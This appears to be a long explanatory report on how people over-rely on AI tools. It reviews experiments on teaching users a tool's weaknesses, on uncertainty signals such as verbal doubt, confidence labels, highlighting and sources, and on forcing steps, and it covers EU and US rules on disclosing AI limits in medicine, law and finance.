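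A pension saver, by contrast, can ask an adviser or postpone the decision instead of choosing between the chatbot's answer and her own guess. Recognising a likely failure therefore helps her even if she doesn't know the right answer. Experiments that force people to answer every question miss this benefit. Researchers could measure it by letting participants decline to answer and deducting more points for a wrong answer than for no answer.

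Team accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the tool's weaknesses. People who practise spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs, for example, may get better at spotting them. Prediction scores avoid this problem, but people who say they wouldn't use the AI for a task may still use it. In the 2021 experiment, workers wrote correct rules, kept them on the screen and still handed the wrong questions to the AI. A designer therefore needs both measures, along with a record of what users did with the tool.

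### Working around a known weakness

Users who understand a weakness can sometimes do more than avoid it. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, by Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), people played a small custom game built in the strategy game StarCraft II and could choose when to use an AI helper. The researchers had planted faults that made the helper stop attacking and walk towards the enemy in certain situations. One fault appeared only when an enemy was in the bottom-left part of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

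Players first played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper again after studying explanations of its behaviour. An experimenter had them read each explanation aloud and say what it meant. Players also saw contrasting examples of the helper playing well and badly.

After the explanations, players chose better when to use the helper. Druce and colleagues also often saw players use their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom-left part of the map, so that the helper never met the situation in which it failed. The researchers found no significant improvement before the explanations, which suggests that practice alone wasn't responsible, although everyone played the rounds in the same order.

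The pension saver might similarly benefit from asking the chatbot about each tax rule separately and taking the answers to an adviser, who would work out how the rules interact. None of these studies tested such a workaround with a chatbot, and it would fail if she didn't know which rules applied to her.

The explanations had to overcome some stubborn beliefs. The players had spent 50 to 100 hours on StarCraft II and were used to the predictable AI of commercial games. Because the helper failed in about a third of the enemy waves, several players decided it was terrible and were reluctant to use it at all. Others understood an explanation but rejected it because a human player would never fail that way. Some said the helper was "scared of the big enemies".

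Real models can have weaknesses that seem as arbitrary as stopping a fight because the number of marines is odd. Designers should show users several examples of such a weakness, next to nearly identical cases where the tool succeeds. Otherwise users may replace the true rule with one that makes more sense to them. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler and more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one that is hard to predict.

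### How many rules people can hold

Each extra rule covers more of the tool's errors but gives the user more to remember. Stringham and colleagues found one weakness worth teaching in GPT-4o's school maths and five in GPT-3.5-turbo's, and they note that five rules are a greater burden to learn than one.

If one rule covers 30% of a tool's errors and users apply it correctly 90% of the time, they will avoid 27% of the errors. If five rules cover 60% but users remember and apply each one only 40% of the time, they will avoid 24%. With five rules, users will probably also apply more of them where they don't belong, as Stringham and colleagues' participants did with sociology.

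The onboarding experiments don't establish a maximum number of lessons to teach users. The 2021 study taught nine examples and the MMLU study taught seven descriptions, but neither compared larger and smaller sets. Even with the simple coloured shapes in the Marvin game, workers did better when the AI's errors followed one short rule than when the errors followed two. A cautious designer might start with one or two rules and add another only if a test shows that it helps users avoid more errors.

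Sometimes the full pattern of an AI's errors is too complicated to teach. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) studied an AI that predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000. They trained a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions, to show where the AI went wrong. The tree had 517 nodes, and the researchers decided that even one path through it could overwhelm users. Instead, they showed users the AI's overall accuracy (80%) and its accuracy for similar people with each prediction.

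In one experiment, 272 people completed ten practice tasks with feedback and then 40 more for a bonus. Participants who saw both figures were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 79.0% of those who saw only the AI's prediction and 78.0% of those who worked without AI. Only the gain over working without AI was significant. Participants who saw the figures didn't report understanding the AI any better.

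Users don't have to remember rules when they see figures like these, but the figures can mislead them. The researchers deliberately included cases in which the AI was wrong even though its accuracy for similar people was high. In those cases, participants who saw the figures followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction.

### When an update makes a rule false

A rule that users have learned well can mislead them when the model changes. The tool in the earlier example gets 100 of 1,000 tax questions wrong. Its users check only the answers to the 160 questions that combine several tax rules, and they act on 20 errors.

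Now suppose an update reduces the total to 60 errors. Only 10 are on the 160 questions that combine rules, and the other 50 are spread over the remaining 840. Users who still follow the old rule catch the 10 errors and act on the other 50. The tool's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, but its users now act on two and a half times as many wrong answers as before. Most of the answers they check are now right.

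*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) studies this problem with an assembly-line game that has the same payoffs as the Marvin game. An update is compatible with what users have learned if the new model is still right where they had come to trust the old one. Developers can encourage this in training by adding an extra penalty for mistakes the old model didn't make.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that this usually loses some accuracy, and tries to reduce the loss by adapting the update to each user. The results varied widely, and some versions of the method made the trade-off worse for some users.

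A firm that rents a commercial model can't retrain it this way, but the firm can record which version each rule describes, retest the rules before moving to a new version, and withdraw any that no longer hold. Any search for new weaknesses should start in the areas where users have learned to trust the model, because they are least likely to check its answers there.

Telling users that a rule has changed may not be enough. Explanations helped Druce and colleagues' players overall, but some players understood correct explanations and still rejected them. A rule that someone has practised for months may also be hard to give up. Neither Mozannar and colleagues nor Stringham and colleagues changed the AI after their lessons, so their results don't show how quickly people would drop an outdated rule. Until someone tests this, it is safer to repeat the practice with cases where the old rule is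 now wrong.

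## Signalling doubt at the moment of the answer

A saver who has learned that a pension chatbot does badly on combined tax rules may not remember this three months later, when she is about to move her money. A signal of doubt next to the answer would reach her as she decides what to do.

| Signal | What the saver sees | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | The same line under every reply, such as "AI can make mistakes" | She is more cautious in general |
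| Doubt in words | "I'm not sure, but…" at the start of some replies | She trusts those replies less |
| Number or label | "62% confident" or "low confidence" | She relies on each reply as much as it deserves |
| Highlighting | Coloured words or steps | She checks the weakest part |
| Explanation and sources | Reasons for the answer, or links to other pages | She can judge or check the answer |
| Visible contradiction | Two statements that can't both be true | She stops assuming that a fluent answer is right |
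| Forcing step | A request for her own answer first, or a button she has to press | She thinks before she accepts |

Researchers usually judge a signal by how often people's final answers match the AI's. A good signal lowers agreement when the AI is wrong but not when it is right, so it reduces overreliance without adding underreliance. If agreement falls equally in both cases, the signal has only made people more suspicious.

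### Standing notices and verification buttons

Liao and Sundar tested a small warning icon, similar to a standing notice, in *Chat but Verify*. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the 477 participants believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one prompt from a list and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

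The researchers varied how conversational the chatbot was and what came with its reply. Some people saw only the reply, and some also saw an icon warning that it might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the reply. Some of them could skip it, and the rest had to press it to continue.

People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those given the choice to check did so.

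People who press an optional button may already be more sceptical, so comparing them with everyone else probably exaggerates the button's effect. Participants also rated the chatbot's credibility instead of making a decision. Because the information was always false, the experiment can't show whether a button would also make people trust correct answers less.

There is little other evidence on standing notices. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a study by Metzger and others in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But in the paper's own experiment, many participants who saw no information about uncertainty checked the answers anyway because they already knew that AI makes mistakes, and such people would learn little from a notice. Colombatto and colleagues' participants had all read a notice and still missed key steps.

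A notice may therefore lower people's trust in a tool a little, but it can't point them to the wrong answers.

### Doubt in words

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after each of several dozen opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
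| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on "I'm fairly sure" as often as on "I would answer", which expresses no doubt, even though a designer might intend the first phrase as a mild warning. The rates for "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" were 32 percentage points apart, though the phrases mean nearly the same thing. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences could easily be chance.

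Doubt expressed in words has a smaller effect when people see a full answer and can look things up. Kim and others (2024) tested this with 404 American online workers and eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers based on replies from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong.

In two of those groups, half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonally for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems…"). The researchers chose these answers at random, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong.

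| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and improved their accuracy. Impersonal doubt moved both measures in the same direction, but not significantly. Neither group did better than people without AI, who mostly searched the web themselves.

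When the AI was wrong, first-person doubt raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, but when it was right, doubt lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. Impersonal doubt had larger effects in both cases, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowering it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. It therefore reduced overreliance but substantially increased underreliance.

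First-person doubt may have worked better overall because it also changed how people treated answers that didn't express it. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw any doubt. The first-person group seems to have become warier of the tool as a whole, and said they were less willing to use it. This explanation is tentative because the breakdown was exploratory and each group had only about 90 to 100 people.

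Random doubt is also a harsh test. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that wording would help people more if it matched the model's confidence.

### Numbers and labels

A number avoids the ambiguity of a phrase like "fairly sure". In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify 32 pictures of plants and animals. Everyone saw a ranked list of suggestions, mostly from an older image-recognition model. About half also saw the probability of each suggestion, shown as a percentage and a bar coloured from green to red.

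People who saw the probabilities identified 57% of the pictures correctly, compared with 52% for those who saw only the list. But anyone who had accepted the first suggestion every time would have scored 59%. Even with the probabilities, people overrode good suggestions too often or accepted the wrong alternatives. Seeing the probabilities didn't significantly change their confidence.

A confidence label can be easier to read than a percentage, but it can also mislead. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their own answer. The simulated AI was right half the time.

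In eight puzzles, the label fitted the answer, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. In seven, it did the reverse. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels fitted and by only 2 when they didn't.

The researchers call the fitting labels well calibrated, but those labels also separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which no real model's confidence does. The 20-point gain therefore better reflects what people could achieve with a nearly perfect signal. The experiment does show that people respond to the label whether or not it is reliable.

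Misleading labels also caused underreliance. People who had started with a wrong answer usually switched when the AI gave the right one with high confidence, but when the AI gave it with low confidence, they kept their own answer more often than they switched.

### Marks on words and steps

A long answer may contain ten correct statements and one false one, and the user can't tell from a single label where to look. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed signals, using a design adapted from Kim's 2024 experiment. They gave 192 Americans with university degrees eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before they decided.

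Everyone saw the same answers, but the display differed. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that linked the main claim to points for and against it, each with its own percentage. A fourth saw words shaded in red, with darker shades for words the model gave a lower probability.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Correct |
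|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Steps in a diagram | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Words in red | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

The marks on words raised people's agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, whether the AI was right or wrong. People trusted the AI more but were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Perhaps an answer with few red words looks as if somebody has already checked the rest. Some participants found the colours a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise".

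The diagram reduced outside checking, but mostly for answers that were right, which suggests that the reduction did limited harm. People with the diagram searched the web for 33.9% of the wrong answers and 15.7% of the right ones. People who were shown no uncertainty information searched for 34.2% of answers overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the searches that people with the diagram still made didn't help them reject more wrong answers.

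None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, though the percentages for whole answers and for steps made people less confident in their own answers. The model's confidence scores were often too high, and the questions were hard to answer even with a search. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got half of the questions wrong.

The displays differed in appearance as well as level of detail, since one was a diagram of arguments and another showed words in red. The researchers also calculated the scores differently for each display, so the experiment can't show which of these differences changed people's behaviour.

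### Why a warning can replace a check

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a kind of internal verification. Reading points for and against a claim takes effort and feels like checking. But every point comes from the same model, so a false pension rule may appear in both the main claim and the argument that supports it.

A mark on one answer may also make the unmarked ones look safe. Suppose a saver has time to check about a third of a chatbot's replies. Once some replies carry a warning, she may spend most of that time on those. If *c* is the share of all errors that fall in marked replies, and a check always exposes an error, then:

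share of errors caught = *c* × (share of marked replies she checks) + (1 − *c*) × (share of unmarked replies she checks)

Suppose a user who checked 34% of all replies at random caught 34% of the errors. Now that warnings mark some replies, she checks 60% of those and 10% of the others. If the marked replies contain 60% of the errors, she catches 40% of all errors. If they contain only 30%, she catches 25%, which is fewer than she caught without the warnings.

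Kim's 2024 experiment provides a rough test of whether people relax when a warning is absent. Seeing doubt on some answers did not make people more likely to accept wrong answers that carried none. On those wrong answers, people were right 33% of the time whether they had seen impersonal doubt elsewhere or no doubt at all, and 44% of the time if they had seen first-person doubt. But doubt appeared on half of the answers, which may have kept people alert, and a rarer warning could have a different effect.

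Other signs of care can reduce scrutiny. In *Is That Clear?*, an assistant gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. For half of them, it first asked two questions about their preferences. Those people spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones.

They were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, someone who had said whether she wanted to fit a smart lock herself was less likely to object if the installation came too late. The assistant had followed her preference but broken a requirement she had been given, and her answer was no evidence that the assistant had met it.

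### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An outside source can contain information the model lacks, so it might allow a real check of the model's answer. In an experiment published in 2025, Kim gave 308 American adults eight hard yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

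| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without other information, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The rows are therefore more informative than the difference between the columns.

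Explanations made people more likely to accept right answers, but also more likely to accept wrong ones. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

The best display depends on how accurate the tool is. When half of the tool's answers are right, people do slightly better with sources alone (52.6% correct) than with sources and an explanation (51.5%). If 90% were right and people responded the same way, they would get 69.2% correct with sources alone and 74.2% with both. People would do equally well with either display if the tool were right about 57% of the time.

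Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain all of the difference. Nearly two-thirds of the people who opened a source in these cases still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

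Links can also make a chatbot seem more credible. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. A chatbot that supplied broken or irrelevant links might gain this credibility without giving users anything to check.

Other research also found that users can miss errors even when they have sources to check. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, many users still believed two deliberately false ChatGPT statements about medical symptoms despite having outside sources. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, only one of 21 people identified a factual error that contradicted a supporting source. Six identified a violation of a stated requirement, which they could find by comparing the answer with the instructions.

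Some of Theta's wrong explanations were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones.

Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, which had arisen by accident, so those questions may just have been easier to get right. No right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have rejected right answers that did.

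Kim also watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and some of them trusted it less when its replies contradicted each other. A designer could have a chatbot answer twice and highlight any disagreement, but this would miss errors that the model repeats in both answers.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the user think. Before showing its reply, a pension chatbot might ask the saver for her own answer or make her wait a few seconds. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI. *Is That Clear?* reviews research on prompts to deliberate and notes that people tend to rate them less favourably even when they work.

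Lower satisfaction matters because a saver who finds the extra step annoying can switch to another chatbot. A firm that judges its design by user ratings may also remove the step that prevents the most errors.

Solving a problem before seeing an AI's answer doesn't always protect people from accepting its mistakes. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, all participants solved each puzzle alone first, yet many still gave up a right answer for a wrong one labelled high-confidence. Since everyone followed this procedure, the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

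A pause can help with a logic puzzle because the solver may be able to work out the answer. It is less useful when a saver needs a tax limit she has never known. In that case, a required step should lead her to evidence, as the button in Liao and Sundar's experiment did. A designer could limit the annoyance by requiring the step only before an expensive action, such as moving a pension.

### One wrong answer with three warnings

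In the Which? test, ChatGPT and Copilot failed to notice that a question gave a false ISA allowance of £25,000. Suppose a chatbot made the same mistake and its designer could choose among three warnings.

| Warning | What the saver reads |
|---|---|
| Blanket warning | "You can pay your full £25,000 ISA allowance into a stocks and shares ISA this year. AI can make mistakes. Check important information." |
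| Vague hedge | "I'm not completely sure, but I think you can pay your full £25,000 ISA allowance into a stocks and shares ISA this year." |
| Specific doubt | "You can pay your full £25,000 ISA allowance into a stocks and shares ISA this year. The £25,000 comes from your question and I haven't checked it. Before you pay in, look up this year's limit on the government's ISA page, linked here." |

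The blanket warning would probably help the saver least. She sees it under every reply, so it gives her no particular reason to doubt the £25,000. The icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment had the same weakness, and people's trust didn't fall unless they went on to check.

The vague hedge should make some savers hesitate. But in Kim's 2024 experiment, people still got nearly half the questions wrong when the AI's wrong answer opened with first-person doubt. The saver also can't tell whether the doubt is about the allowance, the type of account or her eligibility, so she might spend ten minutes reading about stocks and shares ISAs and never look up the limit. If the chatbot often used the same phrase with correct answers, she might reject those too.

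The specific doubt has the best support, although none of these experiments tested one like it. It names the figure in doubt and links to a page where savers can check it. Comparing two numbers should be easier than finding the answer in three general sources, which many of Kim's participants failed to do. But most of those participants never opened a link, so many savers might not open this one. If the developer keeps the current limit on file, it would be better for the chatbot to correct the figure to £20,000.

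The chatbot may assign high confidence to the false figure, so the developer can write a rule that adds the warning whenever a reply repeats an allowance or limit from the user's question. A rule covering every reply about tax would show savers the warning nearly as often as the standing notice, and they might soon ignore it too.

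## Stating and enforcing limits in medicine, law and finance

A designer can put a warning next to an answer, but in a hospital, law firm or bank, other people also affect how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a clinic buys a tool that reads hospital discharge letters and updates each patient's medication list. The manager chooses the tool, a doctor accepts its list, and the patient takes the tablets. They can each do something different about an error, so they need different information.

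| Who | What they need to know | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The institution (clinic, law firm, bank) | How often the tool fails on each type of task, on cases like its own, and in which version | Refuse to buy it, block a task, or pay for a second check |
| The professional (doctor, lawyer, adviser) | Which cases to distrust, and what to do with them | Check the answer, reject it, or pass the case on |
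| The patient or client | That software had a part in the decision, and whom to ask about it | Report something that looks wrong, or ask for a person |

The patient can do the least. She might notice a mention of a drug she stopped taking last year, but she can't tell whether a new dose is right. The manager can do the most, although she may never see any of the tool's answers.

A saver who asks a public chatbot about her pension has all three roles, because she chose the tool, reads the answer and bears any loss. No institution checks the answer before she acts on it, so the measures below would do little for consumers who use the chatbots in Saturn's test. They could help the clients of a firm whose advisers use such tools.

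### Documents that describe a tool's limits

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it, and where it does badly. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) and recommended reporting results separately for different groups of people and different conditions. A system card, which AI companies publish when they release a major model, is usually much longer and covers both the model and its safeguards. Instructions for use come with a product and tell the buyer how to operate it.

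Only the last of these is likely to cover the clinic's own task. A system card may report how a model did on medical exam questions, but the model's developer won't have tested it on this clinic's discharge letters. The company that built the medicines tool could have done so, and the clinic should ask for the results.

There is little evidence that the people these documents are meant for read them or act on them, and US policy now depends partly on whether they do. The US government certifies health software such as patient-record systems. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), developers who supply predictive tools with certified software must provide detailed information about those tools. Officials call these the "AI model card" requirements. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ASTP/ONC, the office in charge, proposes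 to drop them entirely, remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The proposal was not yet final in late August 2026.

One reason the office gives, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, is that nobody has shown that the cards are clinically useful. The other is the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because the cards could be useful even if nobody has shown it yet. Even a very good card won't help doctors if hospitals file it where no doctor sees it. Abolishing the cards would also take the information away from the hospital's buyers, who may have more use for it than doctors do.

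A card can also fail because its facts don't help when the user has to make a decision, as in Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light experiment. For example, "92% accuracy in patients with pneumonia" on a medical card doesn't help a doctor who is using the tool to find out whether a patient has pneumonia.

A fair trial would give a card to some clinics and not others, and put letters with known errors through the tool in both groups. Researchers could then count how many errors the staff caught. Asking doctors whether they found the card helpful would not show whether it helped staff catch more errors.

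### The European rules

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education, policing or medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, such as a clinic, which uses it.

European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what the provider must tell the deployer. The instructions for use have to include, among other things:

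- the system's intended purpose
- the level of accuracy the deployer can expect, and how the provider measured it
- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people
- any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance
- the measures for human oversight

The third item comes closest to a duty to disclose blind spots. If the provider knows that the medicines tool does badly on letters that stop one drug and change the dose of another, it should tell the clinic in the instructions. But the item covers only what the provider knows or could foresee, so its value depends on how hard the provider has looked. A provider could write something vague, such as "accuracy may be lower for complex letters". Article 13 requires information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear",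 and a regulator might decide that this sentence is neither complete nor clear. The article doesn't explicitly require a failure rate for each type of task.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate, to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it.

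Awareness may achieve little, as the FCA's survey of young investors suggested. An overseer can know about automation bias and still approve 200 lists in an afternoon because the clinic has given her no time to read the letters. The provider designs the screen and the clinic sets the workload, so neither can prevent the bias alone. The article lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

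None of this is binding yet for high-risk systems. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of system | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, including biometrics, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and the administration of justice | 2 December 2027 |
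| Systems built into regulated products, including medical devices, machinery and aviation equipment | 2 August 2028 |

The Act therefore applies to medicine last. The amendment also lets the Commission limit the Act's application where a sector's own laws already contain equivalent AI requirements, so the rules for medical devices could change again before 2028.

The amendment also softened a duty that bears on blind spots. According to White & Case, organisations previously had to ensure that staff who use AI knew enough about it, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. A clinic that runs a training course therefore faces less legal risk if a doctor still doesn't know enough afterwards.

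Many tools that lawyers and savers use may fall outside the high-risk rules. The entry on justice mainly concerns tools for courts, so it probably doesn't cover a solicitor's AI research assistant. A general chatbot that explains pension rules probably isn't covered by the high-risk rules either.

### The American rules

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate medical software if it counts as a device. Software that helps health professionals make decisions isn't a device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA interpreted in new guidance on 29 January 2026. Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, must support a professional's judgment without replacing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation.

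The fourth criterion makes disclosure a way to avoid regulation as a device. To meet it, developers are advised by FDA to state in the software or its labelling who the intended users and patients are, what information the tool needs, and how it was built and tested. The test results should let doctors judge how the tool might perform on their patients, including groups for which it is untested or its performance varies widely. The software should also flag problems with the individual case, such as missing or corrupted data.

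If the medicines tool followed this advice, its screen might show the doctor that page two of the letter was unreadable. The guidance also warns against overloading the reader and suggests putting the most relevant information first.

But the guidance is non-binding, and it mainly covers whether the software is intended to let doctors review its reasoning, not whether they do. It states only that some developers may need to run usability tests. A tool could therefore meet the criterion by providing an excellent explanation, even if busy doctors never open it.

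The FDA considers software for urgent, critical decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It treats software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours as a device, but doesn't intend to enforce device rules on a similar tool that predicts a patient's future risk from standard information such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The agency's passage on automation bias, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribes in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), explains that urgency makes people more likely to follow wrong advice and more likely to do nothing when the software fails to prompt them.

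Omissions, the second kind of error, are easy to forget when writing a limitation statement. If the medicines tool leaves out a new drug, the doctor sees a tidy list with no wrong entry to reject.

The new guidance is more permissive in one respect. Software that gives a doctor only one recommendation would normally fail the third criterion. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether only one option was appropriate. That may be hardest to judge where the tool has a blind spot, because a tool that has missed an alternative will also present its answer as the only one.

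The FDA treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers as a medical device, because the exception applies only to tools for professionals. Yet in September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools were multiplying. People who describe their symptoms to a general chatbot are therefore using a tool the FDA has not reviewed as a medical device.

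FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) includes an example of a model card for AI medical devices. It was issued as a draft in January 2025 and was still a draft in July 2026. Meanwhile, another American health agency proposes to abolish model cards for patient-record software.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one idea in the paper, a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors. A tool would first be tested outside the clinic, and its performance would then have to be confirmed in clinical use. The paper also suggests that manufacturers may need to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product,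 since a change to that model could alter the product's weaknesses. The FDA has not adopted these ideas as policy and is taking comments until 19 October.

### How clinicians, patients and lawyers handle wrong answers

The case for going beyond disclosure rests on how people behave when a tool is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, sometimes with an AI model's prediction.

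Some clinicians saw a model that had been deliberately given a blind spot, such as rating pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a model with a blind spot lowered it by 11.3 points.

The researchers also tested whether explanations would reveal the fault. The explanations were coloured areas on the chest X-ray showing what had influenced the model. For the biased models, these areas often had nothing to do with the disease. Clinicians who saw them were still 9.1 percentage points less accurate than without AI, which was not significantly better than with the biased opinion alone.

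If these effects carried over to real wards, a model with such a bias would do more harm than good once the bias affected about a fifth of patients (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). This rough figure comes from a survey with written cases, in which clinicians couldn't examine anyone or ask a colleague. The researchers also didn't test the obvious remedy of telling clinicians that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80.

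Patients also have to know what to tell the chatbot. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
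|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer chatbots may ask better questions. But the gap between the rows shows that a failure rate from testing the model alone can be far too low for a limitation statement, because it leaves out errors that arise between the model and the person. A clinic should measure how often the final list is wrong when its own staff use the tool.

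Lawyers have had an unusually clear warning that AI tools can invent cases. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. The story was reported worldwide, and many courts and bar associations issued warnings. Yet by the end of 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases involving material invented by AI.

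The database can't show what share of lawyers make this mistake. It includes many people who represented themselves and may never have heard the warnings, and it misses fabrications that nobody noticed. The use of AI also grew quickly over those years, so the rate of mistakes may have fallen while the number rose. Still, publicity and fines haven't stopped them.

Tools built for lawyers reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Because these tools search real legal databases, the error was often a real case cited for a claim it didn't support. A lawyer who only checks that the case exists won't notice this kind of error.

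### Blocking, routing and second checks

An institution can enforce a tool's limits as well as tell users about them. It can block the tool from doing a task, route the task to a person, or allow the tool's answer only after a second check. A law firm could require someone to open every cited case and mark the passage that supports the claim before the firm files anything. This would catch invented cases even if the lawyer forgot that the tool produces them, and it would also catch real cases that don't support the claim.

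Enforced limits suit serious, predictable errors. If nobody could predict which cases are risky, the institution would have to block everything. Telling professionals about a limit works better when they know something about the case that the institution doesn't and have time to use it. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has never tolerated a certain drug, a fact that no rule in the software would take into account.

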